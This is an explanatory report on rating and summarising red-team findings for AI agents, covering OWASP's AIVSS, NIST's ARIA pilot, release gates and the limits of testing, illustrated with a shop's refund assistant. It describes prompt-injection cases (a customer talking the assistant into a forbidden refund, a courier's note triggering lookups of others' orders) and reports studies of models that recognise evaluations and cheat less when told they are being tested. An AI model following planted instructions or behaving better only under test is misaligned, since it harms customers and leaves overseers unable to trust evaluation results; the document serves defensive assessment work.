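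| Interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical | 7.6 High | 6.1 Medium |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical | 8.1 High | 6.5 Medium |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 High | 6.9 Medium | 5.5 Medium |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 High | 5.9 Medium | 4.7 Medium |

The examples score from 2.1 to 9.4 under CVSS and fall into all four severity bands. Under AIVSS, seven are Critical and three are High. AIVSS, for example, puts a city's water supply shutting down and an agent failing to keep proper logs less than one point apart, at 9.2 and 8.3.

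The formula makes this clustering likely for any capable agent. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, the uplift covers about 73% of the distance to 10, so even a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 reaches 7.3. Unless the company gets credit for its defences, every finding on such an agent will be High or Critical, and the bands will be of little use to developers choosing what to fix first.

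OWASP chose these scenarios to illustrate serious risks, so real findings may be more varied. But the shop's assistant still gets a high score, even though it is much simpler than most of the agents in the examples. It could score 1 each for autonomy, language and persistence, because it acts alone, takes instructions in ordinary language and keeps notes between conversations. A reasonable assessor might give it 0.5 each for tools, context, non-determinism and opacity, and 0 for the rest, for a total of 5. This raises the score for the wrongful £50 refund from 5.3 to 7.6, which is High. The shop's managers might reasonably disagree with that rating if they can reverse the payment and few customers try the trick.

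Some of the factor scores in OWASP's examples are also open to dispute. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually changes what an assistant is trying to do over several sessions. OWASP gives the assistant 1 for self-modification because it updates its own goals, but the scoring guide reserves 1 for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A score of 0.5 seems a closer fit. That change alone would lower the result from 7.1 to 6.7, and the finding from High to Medium.

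In the untraceability example, the missing logs are the flaw being scored, but they also raise the opacity score to its maximum, so the uplift counts the same problem twice. In the impersonation example, an attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive, and most of the factor scores describe the attacker's own agent. The victim's company cannot make that agent less autonomous, so those scores don't help it decide what to change.

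### What the mitigation factor can hide

The highest possible score before mitigation is 10. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which limits it to 6.7 and rules out a High rating. Partial mitigation limits the score to 8.3, which rules out Critical. With strong mitigation, all ten of OWASP's examples would be Medium, including the complete takeover of a computer through a compromised software library.

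OWASP describes the CVSS score as a "baseline risk floor", but the mitigation factor can lower the final score below that floor. With strong mitigation, this happens in seven of the ten examples. The supply chain finding, for instance, falls from 9.3 under CVSS to 6.5 under AIVSS.

A large reduction can be justified if, for example, the shop's payment code rejects every improper refund. Misleading the assistant then costs the shop nothing, and even Medium may be too severe. But the same reduction applies to every strong defence, regardless of what it prevents or what would happen if it failed.

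Red-team results can help with this judgement, because OWASP requires strong defences to work under realistic conditions. If the team triggered the weakness with all defences switched on, the assessor should count those defences as strong only if they reliably limited the damage. The assessor also needs to check whether the CVSS score already reflects the defences. In the goal manipulation example, OWASP rates attack complexity as High partly because the attacker has to avoid safety filters. Applying a lower mitigation factor for those filters would count them twice.

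OWASP answers some of these objections by explaining that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so they rank findings but do not measure the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, so OWASP also tells assessors not to average scores. It wants readers to rely on the bands and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equally urgent, while the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 matters because those scores fall in different bands.

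Emphasising the bands over the decimals discourages false precision, but it makes the mitigation problem worse, because the judgement about mitigation is the one that most easily changes a finding's band. The formula also adds ordinal ratings as if they were measured quantities. Adding the ten factors treats two partial capabilities as equal to one full capability, and gives an agent's use of ordinary language the same weight as its freedom to act without approval. OWASP lists the factors that matter most for each kind of risk, but does not give them extra weight in the calculation.

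OWASP also says the values still need calibration. It calls the 0.67 floor "a provisional anchor" agreed on by the project's contributors, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. OWASP argues that a floor is needed because agents behave unpredictably, so no defence can remove all the risk. This supports limiting the reduction, but not the specific value of 0.67. Until data support that value, assessors can reduce the problem by reporting the score both with and without mitigation, along with the evidence for the rating.

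### Attack success rate and the formula

The AIVSS formula does not include the attack success rate. The refund attack scores 7.6 whether it works in 1 or 100 of 200 attempts, although the higher rate would cost the shop a hundred times as much. This is surprising because OWASP's introduction to the method says that the unpredictability of agents requires a shift from "exploitability" to "probability".

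The closest input is the non-determinism factor, which measures how much an agent's behaviour varies, but it can move the score in the wrong direction. The refund finding would score 7.4 if the assistant behaved identically every time and the attack always worked (a factor of 0), but 7.8 if the assistant's behaviour varied widely and the attack only sometimes worked (a factor of 1).

The success rate can still inform the mitigation rating. If a new filter reduces successful attacks from 50% to 1%, the shop has evidence that the filter works. OWASP does not specify how large a reduction counts as strong, so the shop would have to decide that before the test. The finding record should also list the success rate next to the severity score, because readers can't work out the rate from the score.

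### When to restrict the agent first

Sometimes the uplift is larger than the CVSS score. The goal manipulation example has a CVSS score of 2.1 and an uplift of 5.0. OWASP takes this as a sign that most of the risk comes from how the company has set up the agent, and recommends restricting the agent before patching the flaw. The company could give it fewer tools, shorten its memory or have people approve more of its actions. OWASP recommends the same approach for the poisoned memory example, although its uplift is smaller than its CVSS score.

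The formula supports this advice only modestly. In the goal manipulation example, removing the assistant's long-term memory would lower the finding's score from 7.1 to 6.3, while a patch that reduced the CVSS score from 2.1 to 1.0 would lower the finding's score to 6.7. Either change would move the finding to Medium.

The better reason for the advice is that no patch reliably stops prompt injection, whereas limits on the agent also protect against attacks the team has not found. But when developers can remove a flaw completely, as with the missing permission check in the shop's order tool, they should do so right away, even if the uplift is large. The shop can decide afterwards whether the assistant needs its long-term memory.

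## Turning findings into risk scores for leadership

A severity score describes one finding, but managers have to decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw the whole assistant. For each finding, they can pay for a repair or accept the risk. The shop's managers might release the assistant with its refund tool switched off, have a developer repair the order tool within a week, and accept that the assistant sometimes describes a kettle badly.

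### What managers need to know about a finding

Suppose the red team reports two findings, and the assessors rate both High. In one, a customer talks the assistant into a refund that the rules forbid. In the other, a courier's note makes the assistant look up someone else's order.

| Item | Wrongful refund | Courier's note |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | High |
| Likelihood | 10 of 200 attempts succeeded | 14 of 20 attempts succeeded |
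| Exposure | Anyone with a customer account | Courier staff who can edit delivery notes |
| Business process | Payments | Handling of customers' data |
| Owner and deadline | Payments developer, next release | Developer of the order tool, one week |
| Remaining uncertainty | How many customers will try it | Whether an outsider can read the order's details |

The refund attack costs the shop money it may be able to afford, while the courier's note could expose customers who never agreed to the risk. This difference appears in the other rows but not in the severity rating.

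OWASP gives the chief information security officer the job of explaining such differences, putting critical risks into business terms, and taking the findings and repair plans to the board of directors. The system's owners define how much risk is acceptable and argue for the money to make repairs.

### Counts, grids and coverage tables

Few directors will read 40 finding records, so the team has to summarise them. The simplest summary is a count by severity band, such as one Critical, six High and nine Medium. The count depends partly on how much testing the team does. If the shop pays for one week of testing in March and three in September, the count may rise even if the assistant has become safer. The six High findings may also share a single cause.

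A board that sets a target of zero findings gives its staff a reason to test less. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because unrealistic expectations can lead an organisation to waste scarce resources.

Another common summary is a grid that places each finding by likelihood and impact, often coloured from green to red. Because each rating covers a wide range, the grid can rank findings in the wrong order. Suppose the shop's grid defines Medium likelihood as 10% to 50% a year and Medium impact as £1,000 to £10,000. A fault with a 45% chance of costing £9,000 is Medium on both scales. A fault with a 55% chance of costing £1,100 is Medium for impact but High for likelihood, so it ranks higher, even though its expected loss is £605 and the other fault's is £4,050.

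A grid can also hide how uncertain an estimate is. The shop can only guess how many customers will try the attack, so the expected loss from wrongful refunds could be anywhere from £100 to £10,000 a month. Drawing the risk as a line between those two positions, instead of a single dot, would show the range.

A coverage table lists the OWASP entries and marks which ones the team tested. It is useful for finding gaps, but a tick can stand for very different amounts of evidence:

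| Entry | With ticks only | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt injection | Tested | 1,200 attempts through chat, manuals and courier notes; three findings |
| LLM05:2026 Data and model poisoning | Tested | Supplier's route into the document store only; no access to the model's training data |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | Tested | 11 questions in English, none in Polish; no findings |

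Even if the 11 questions were a random sample of what customers ask in English, the true error rate could be up to about 24% despite a clean result. NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low, so the table should mark risks the team could not measure at all as untested.

A completed checklist can also reassure managers who have not understood the tests. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) makes this point about a draft NIST method for designing evaluations, arguing that showing a process is complete is different from understanding the evaluation.

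### Why OWASP forbids averaging

The shortest summary is one overall number, and the obvious way to get it is to average the severity scores. OWASP tells assessors not to do this with AIVSS scores. Suppose three findings score 9.4, 4.1 and 4.0:

(9.4 + 4.1 + 4.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 5.8

One finding is Critical, but the average score is Medium. The average can also move in the wrong direction. It rises to 9.4 if developers repair the two Medium findings and leave the Critical one, and it falls to 4.7 if they repair nothing and the testers find five more faults that each score 4.0.

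Averages mislead because AIVSS scores are only a ranking. Suppose a finding that scores 4.0 would cost the shop £1,000, one that scores 7.0 would cost £20,000, and one that scores 9.4 would cost £1 million. An assistant with findings of 9.4 and 4.0 averages 6.7, while one with two findings of 7.0 averages 7.0. The second assistant looks worse, although it could cost the shop only £40,000, compared with £1,001,000 for the first.

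Other single numbers have faults too. The median of the three original scores is 4.1, which also hides the Critical finding. A total grows with the amount of testing. The maximum, 9.4, reflects the worst finding but is the same for one such finding as for ten, so managers may see no progress until developers have fixed them all.

OWASP treats each finding, with its severity band, as the unit of analysis. If the board wants a short summary, the team can report the highest band that still has unrepaired findings, then count and name them. This requires only ranking and counting. It is also harder to manipulate than an average, which a team could lower by reporting more trivial faults. NIST lists gaming and oversimplification among the common problems with measures of AI risk.

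### Release gates

A release gate is a point where a system cannot proceed until someone approves it. OWASP recommends gates for high-risk agents before deployment and divides the decisions between two groups.

A senior AI governance board decides which kinds of agent the organisation allows, whether they may run in development, testing or live use, and the minimum controls for each level of risk. Its members include the heads of security, law, privacy and risk, a senior leader who can judge the effects on people, and someone responsible for the business rules agents must follow.

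A separate committee of security, privacy, compliance and engineering specialists classifies each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before deployment and again when it changes significantly. The classification determines how much testing and review the agent needs, whether a person must approve its actions, and whether the release has to go to the governance board or a small release committee. Low-risk agents can go through a shorter process.

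OWASP leaves the classification to the committee's judgement, with AIVSS scores as one input. That is sensible, because almost every capable agent would go to the board if the scores alone decided it. Even the shop's £50 refund finding is High, and if the directors had to review every release, they would probably start approving them without reading the reports. A small shop does not have enough executives for two committees, but it could still separate the roles by having one person classify the assistant and another, who did not build it, approve the release.

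An approval should apply only to the system the team tested. OWASP calls for a new assessment when the organisation adds a tool, model, memory store or outside connection, when new attack methods appear, and at scheduled risk reviews. It also wants assessors to consider combinations of systems. An assistant that reads couriers' notes and an assistant that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but connecting them could let whoever writes the notes send out customers' data.

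### The proposed decision-tree method

The AIVSS project is also adapting Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) for AI agents. An SSVC assessor works through a tree of questions that leads to an action, without any arithmetic. OWASP intends SSVC to complement the severity bands by turning scores into decisions that suit a particular organisation.

OWASP's version is still a draft, but a simple tree for the shop illustrates the idea:

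1. Could the harm exceed the shop's risk tolerance? If not, the managers accept the risk for now and schedule a repair.
2. If it could, can the shop switch off the affected function and keep the rest of the assistant running? If so, the managers restrict the assistant until a repair passes a retest. If not, they withhold or withdraw it.

The two findings have the same severity rating but lead to different actions. At about 40 attempts a month, the refund finding stays within the shop's £500 limit, so the managers schedule a repair. The courier's note could disclose a customer's address, which the shop does not tolerate at all. The team has not shown that an outsider can read the details, but the managers should assume one can until a test rules it out. They switch off order lookups and let the assistant keep answering questions about returns.

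A manager who disagrees with the action a tree recommends can see which answer produced it. But the tree still has sharp boundaries, since an expected loss of £499 leads to one action and £501 to another. The answers also depend on the same uncertain estimates as the grid.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried another way of summarising results, in a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot used three harmless scenarios, which NIST (2025) chose to stand in for more serious risks:

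| Scenario | What red-teamers tried to cause | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | The application reveals a plot twist | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | A recipe breaks the user's dietary restrictions | Risks of personalised AI, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | The application confidently gives false travel information | False statements that a model presents as fact |

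NIST tested applications in three ways. Model testing used short scripts, ranging from three prompts for TV Spoilers to eight for Meal Planner. In red-teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it should and should not tell users. In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary task, such as planning a trip, then answered questions about it. NIST also counted withholding permitted information as a violation, so an application could not get a perfect score by refusing everything.

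*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in an online red-teaming exercise open to any adult living in the United States. The exercise ran in September and October 2024 and targeted three language models. Afterwards, NIST asked red-teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. A board would also find the effort estimates useful, because a weakness that an amateur can exploit in five minutes is more urgent than one that takes an expert a week.

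Seven annotators then made 1,582 judgements about 508 conversations. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had violated a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. A summary that reported only the violations would omit the 15% of judgements that were inconclusive.

### How the index combines the results

NIST combines the testers' answers and the annotators' judgements in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). Contextual robustness is how well a system maintains its performance in varied circumstances. The pilot used the index to score the risk that an application was not valid and reliable, from 0 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives results for three applications, based on 196 annotated sessions and the answers of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers.

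| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV summaries | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score is the highest of the three test scores. If NIST had averaged them, application C would have scored 4.2, and its poor result in model testing would have been much less obvious.

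NIST arranges the scores in what Greenberg and colleagues call a measurement tree. The overall score is at the top, and the three kinds of test are below it. Each kind divides into annotators' judgements and, for the tests with human participants, the participants' opinions. The scores for individual questions are below these, and the separate answers are at the bottom. Every point in the tree has a stated rule for combining the scores beneath it, so a reader can trace the overall score back to the evidence.

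Application C's score of 6.30 can be traced to the model testing, where annotators' judgements produced risk scores of 9.00 for basic functionality and 7.00 for response quality. Greenberg and colleagues caution that these scores come from small samples. They suggest that users may have missed problems the annotators saw, that the model may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not represent how people plan meals. Taking the maximum prevents averaging from hiding a bad result, but it also allows the least reliable test to determine the overall score.

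Application B's score of 4.29, by contrast, comes from field testing, where people found the application unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. Their answers gave it a risk score of zero for revealing spoilers, although annotators' judgements of guardrail violations in the same kind of test gave it 3.26. A manager who saw only the overall score might pay for stronger security, when the main complaint was that the application wasn't very useful.

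NIST still averages scores below the top level of the tree, using means, and some medians for field testing. In application A's model testing, guardrail violations scored 3.00, but three of the other four questions scored zero and the fourth 0.62, so the average was only 0.72. OWASP's objection applies here too, because many of the underlying answers are ratings that give an order but not a distance. Unlike an ordinary average, though, the tree lets a reader find the 3.00 behind the 0.72.

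Trees also show when two systems can't be simply ranked. Greenberg and colleagues count one tree as less than or equal to another only if both have the same structure and rules and the relation holds at every corresponding point. Suppose a new filter lowers the shop's risk from refund attacks but makes the assistant give more false answers. Neither version is then better throughout the tree, and the managers have to decide which risk matters more. With an overall number, that decision would be built into the weights.

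### NIST's cautions about the scores

NIST says comparing the three applications' scores is not meaningful because each performed a different task. The scores also have no margins of error, so Greenberg and colleagues use them to describe the applications, not to rank them. They list formal validation of the index as future work, and NIST plans to study how to carry uncertainty through the tree and whether some questions should count more than others.

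NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also states that ARIA is not designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. A company should therefore not present a CoRIx score to its board as proof that a system is safe. Borrowing CoRIx's structure is easier to justify than borrowing its numbers. Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient".

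The shop could build its own tree with severity bands instead of decimals. The top level would show the highest band among unrepaired findings. The next would list the affected business processes, such as payments, customers' data and advice, each with its own highest band. The lowest would list individual findings with their success rates and numbers of attempts. Taking the highest band at each level uses only the order of the bands, so it complies with OWASP's rule. A director could trace a "High" rating down to the test results behind it, such as "10 of 200 attempts".

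### Comparing the result with the risk tolerance

In GOVERN 2.3 of the AI RMF, NIST expects executives to take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The framework has no pass mark, so executives set the risk tolerance, and someone then has to compare the test results with that tolerance.

A severity score is poorly suited to that comparison because the shop set its tolerance in pounds per month, and no formula converts an AIVSS score of 7.6 into pounds. The team has to estimate the loss from the success rate, the number of attempts and the cost of each success. With 10 successes in 200 independent attempts, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. At 40 attempts a month and £50 a refund, the expected monthly loss is £60 to £180, well below the £500 limit. It would reach £500 at 200 attempts a month if the true rate is 5%, or at about 110 if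 it is 9%.

The managers also need to know what the assistant is worth. NIST's *Manage* describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. A red team usually reports only the risks, so someone else has to report the benefits, such as how many complaints the assistant settles and what it would cost to have staff do the work. A loss of £180 a month may be acceptable if the refund tool saves £3,000 in wages, but not if hardly anyone uses it.

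Once the managers have decided, they record the decision and the risk that remains. For the refund finding, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release with the refund tool on; accept the risk until the payment code enforces the refund rules |
| Risk tolerance | £500 a month, approved before testing began |
| Test result | 10 successes in 200 attempts; expected loss of £60 to £180 a month |
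| Remaining risk | The loss could pass the limit if more than about 110 customers a month try the attack |
| Condition | Staff check refunds weekly and switch off the tool if wrongful payments reach £300 in a month |
| Approval | Name of the executive, date, and version of the assistant |
| Expiry | Six months, or any change to the model, instructions or tools |

The condition matters because the estimate of 40 attempts is the weakest part of the calculation. If the estimate is wrong, the weekly check should show this before the loss becomes large. The shop can also add the finding to its general risk register, as OWASP suggests, so directors see it next to risks such as fire and fraud.

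Companies have good reason to keep their own versions of these reports private, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. Outsiders therefore have little evidence about how directors use the scores, or whether a tree leads to better decisions than a single number. The ARIA pilot provides no such evidence because its participants tested applications but did not have to decide whether to release them. A company could run a small trial by giving the same findings to two groups of managers, one with an average score and the other with a tree, and comparing what each group chose to release.

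## What these assessments cannot show

The shop's managers could weigh the refund attack because the red team had triggered it and measured how often it worked. Tests that find nothing are harder to interpret, because a clean result depends on who looked, for how long and at which version of the assistant.

### When every attack fails

These assessments can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none, however many attacks fail. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested was still open to some form of bypass. Published work has also found that defences are weaker against attackers who adapt to them.

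However, a bypass can take far more work than it used to. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours, about 40 times as long, in a later one. That might be enough protection for the shop, since someone who spends seven hours working out how to get an improper £50 refund earns about £7 an hour. But if that person posts the method online, other customers can copy it in a minute.

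Slower attacks also make short tests less informative. Suppose skilled testers need seven hours on average to break an assistant, and their chance of success is the same in every hour. A team that stops after four hours has a 56% chance of finding nothing, compared with less than 1% for a team that continues for 40 hours. Managers who read that testers found no way in should therefore ask how long the testers looked.

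### Risks outside the list

A perfect result on all ten OWASP entries is little evidence about risks outside the list. Suppose the shop's assistant approves 90% of valid refund requests from customers who write fluent English, but only 75% of equally valid requests from customers who don't. Bias is not one of the ten entries, so a team that works only from the list could miss this difference in every test. Testers who thought to check for it would need only about 100 requests in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

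Testers' habits can narrow the search further. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined six exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept probing the same area because harmful output was easy to get there. Crowd workers and visitors to live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they may never have tried more complicated attacks.

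The same survey found that, of 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with harms that the survey treats as unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. The count is from early 2024, before the large competitions that tested agents for data leaks and forbidden actions, so the balance may have changed. In 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* still described red-teaming practice as narrowly focused on technical vulnerabilities in models.

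Red-teaming is still useful despite these limits, but they are reasons to use other methods as well. Feffer and colleagues found that in all six exercises it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They recommend combining it with audits and impact assessments, and naming significant risks that the testers knowingly left out. The shop could have its complaints staff spend a day testing, since they know what customers struggle with and have never seen the OWASP list. It could also compare past refund decisions for different groups of customers, which might reveal the unequal treatment without any attack.

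### How results go out of date

A red team tests the assistant as it is on a particular day. If the shop adds ten manuals a week, after six months its document store will contain 260 manuals that the team never tested. By then, the supplier may also have released a new version of the model, and the developers may have rewritten the instructions or connected another tool. Repeating the old attacks shows whether the old repairs still work, but a new tool can introduce weaknesses that those attacks don't test.

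*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuing to measure a system after release, because most tests before release take place in controlled conditions that cannot reproduce real use. The report, which NIST published as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories and describes what remains difficult in each.

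| Category | What the shop could watch | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether a weekly sample of replies agrees with the returns policy | Verified correct answers often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist |
| Operations | Response times and the cost of each conversation | Logs sit in several separate systems |
| Human factors | Whether staff still read refund requests before approving them | Researchers know little about how people change their behaviour as they use AI |
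| Security | Refund requests that the payment code rejects | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the assistant keeps customers' data longer than the law allows | Rules change, and they differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers get fewer refunds | Incident logs can miss small harms spread over thousands of people |

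There is also no agreement on when to test again. Workshop participants asked how often organisations should re-evaluate a system, and whether they should do so on a fixed schedule or in response to particular events. NIST (2026) listed the right frequency of monitoring as an open question when it released the report on 9 March.

The shop has to choose a rule before there is an answer. Its approval for the refund tool expires after six months or after any change to the model, instructions or tools. If it added changes to the document store to that list, the approval would expire almost at once, because ten new manuals arrive each week. It would be more practical to run automatic tests on each batch of manuals and bring back human testers when the model or a tool changes.

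Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views and published research but did not test any monitoring method. Their report is good evidence of where organisations are having difficulty, but not of how quickly red-team results lose their value.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If the model behaves better when it detects a possible test, the results will be too favourable.

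A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used tools that examine a model's internal workings. An automated judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports these figures and argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

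Two experiments tried to measure that effect. The smaller one, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task for this comparison, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

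In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent encounters a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

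These results may be compatible, because peralice's added sentence revealed part of the test's purpose as well as its existence. Together, they suggest that a test can make a model look safer or less safe than it is in use, so the shop cannot correct for this just by assuming its results are too good.

When a model suspects a test, the effect on the assessment of a business application depends on what the team is testing. Alignment evaluations examine a model's own choices, such as whether it cheats when it can. Most tests of the shop's assistant check whether an outsider can misdirect the model and whether the surrounding code then limits the damage. The payment code applies the same limit whether or not the model suspects a test, so the 96% figure is irrelevant to that part of the assessment.

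A model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect the measured rate of prompt injection. A made-up brand or an odd order number may make the test look artificial. The model might then ignore the planted instruction, or follow it because a test seems harmless. AISI's figure does not show which is more likely. It also comes from one of the most advanced models, while many business applications use cheaper models that may be less likely to notice a test.

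The shop can reduce the problem by making its test data more realistic, for instance by adapting old conversations after removing personal details. It can then compare the test copy with the live assistant on a behavior that the shop can observe in both. If the assistant refers 5% of refund requests to staff during tests but 20% in real use, the test conditions are probably unrepresentative, whatever the cause. OpenAI is starting to track this kind of gap for its own models, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among the methods.

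### Incentives and the charge of "security theater"

Even a well-designed test can serve mainly to reassure people. Feffer and colleagues wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three published specific examples of what the testers found, and none gave the full cost. Outsiders often could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems. Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming could become "an approval-stamping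 process", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without saying what it found or fixed.

They also explain why this could happen without dishonesty. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release because its employer wants to sell the product. An outside team may be more willing to recommend a block but usually has no power to enforce it.

Hiring an outside vendor adds another conflict of interest. The company chooses what the vendor may test, and the vendor may want another contract. The vendor could exaggerate its findings to sell more testing, or understate them for a client that needs a clean report to show a buyer. The company can weaken both incentives by agreeing on the scope and fee in advance, and by having the executive who approves the release, rather than the developers, hire the testers.

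The absence of blocked releases is weak evidence for the charge, because a developer that has repaired the faults has a good reason to release the model. The missing information about repairs is more serious. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether an exercise was useful or ceremonial. Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching public reports, and they accept that companies may do effective work in private. They criticize the claims people make for red-teaming but regard the testing itself as necessary.

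Public information has improved since then. NIST and OWASP have published much of the guidance that Feffer and colleagues asked for. Microsoft's red team has described its methods and several cases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether current red-teaming works. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, a developer published results that cast doubt on its own tests.

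Developers also give more detail about how test results affect a release. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports mixed results on its standard safety tests and raises its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the filters on the public version. Only vetted users get direct access to the version with looser safeguards. Outside testing by METR, a research organisation, supported Anthropic's assessment of how far the model could speed up AI research.

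These improvements mostly concern the developers of large models. A customer of the shop still cannot tell whether anyone tested the refund assistant. The shop has good reason to keep attack text private, but it could safely publish the four items that Feffer and colleagues consider the minimum: the resources used, the results against goals set beforehand, the repairs, and any other evaluations. For example, it might briefly state that two people tested the assistant for five days in English only, and that developers repaired both serious faults and had them retested.

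### Whether following the frameworks reduces incidents

A company could test its systems well without using either OWASP or NIST, and it could cover every entry in both frameworks but fix none of the problems it found. To find out whether following a framework prevents harm, researchers would need to compare incidents at organisations that follow it with those at similar organisations that don't.

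Neither the best-known work on red-teaming nor OWASP's incident collection shows whether following the OWASP list or the AI RMF reduces incidents. CAISI measured how often attackers could hijack agents, Microsoft described what its testers found, and NIST's ARIA pilot tried out a way of scoring applications. OWASP's collection shows which kinds of failure people record, but it does not include a comparison group of organisations that followed the list and had no incident.

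Public records would be a poor basis for the comparison. According to Rao and colleagues, each incident database uses its own criteria, and organisations have little incentive to report what went wrong. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Organisations that follow a framework may also keep better logs and so discover more incidents, which would make the framework look harmful. However, careful organisations are more likely to adopt a framework and might have had fewer incidents anyway, which would bias the comparison in the framework's favour.

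The study would also have to be large. If 2% of applications had a serious incident each year and following a framework halved that, researchers would need about 2,300 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A company with thousands of internal assistants could run such a study by randomly choosing which to assess first, then comparing actual losses and disclosures, but a single shop would have too few applications.

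Some individual repairs have better evidence behind them. A framework may have prompted someone to look for the fault, but the benefit comes from fixing it. When Microsoft's testers found an outdated video program, the developers updated it and isolated it from the network. When the shop adds the missing permission check to its order tool, a courier's note can no longer make that tool return a stranger's order.

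### Limiting what a fooled model can damage

Nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so OWASP's 2026 edition advises developers to limit the damage a successful injection can do, mainly by giving the model fewer tools and narrower permissions.

For the shop, this changes what the managers need to know. They have decided to accept at most £500 a month in wrongful refunds. They could rely on the model to resist attacks, or they could have the payment code stop automatic refunds once the month's total reaches £500 and send the rest to staff. With 4,000 attempts a month, the two approaches compare as follows:

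| Question | Relying on the model | Relying on the payment code |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true? | No more than 0.25% of attempts succeed | The code enforces the monthly limit |
| What evidence would support it? | About 1,200 independent attempts without a success | A review of the code, and direct requests just below and above the limit |
| What could make it false? | A new attack, a new model or a change to the instructions | A fault in the code, or a later change to it |
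| What would the shop lose in automatic refunds if every attempt succeeded? | £200,000 | £500 |

A passed test matters less when the payment code enforces a £500 limit, because the loss no longer depends on the attack success rate. The limit holds even if testers missed the best attack or the supplier has changed the model since the test. Red-teaming is still useful for finding routes around the limit, such as another tool that can issue store credit.

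Honest customers' refunds also count towards the £500 monthly limit, so ten ordinary refunds of £50 would use it up. An attacker could do the same on the first day of the month. In either case, other customers would then have to wait for staff. The shop could set a higher limit, but then it could lose more money.

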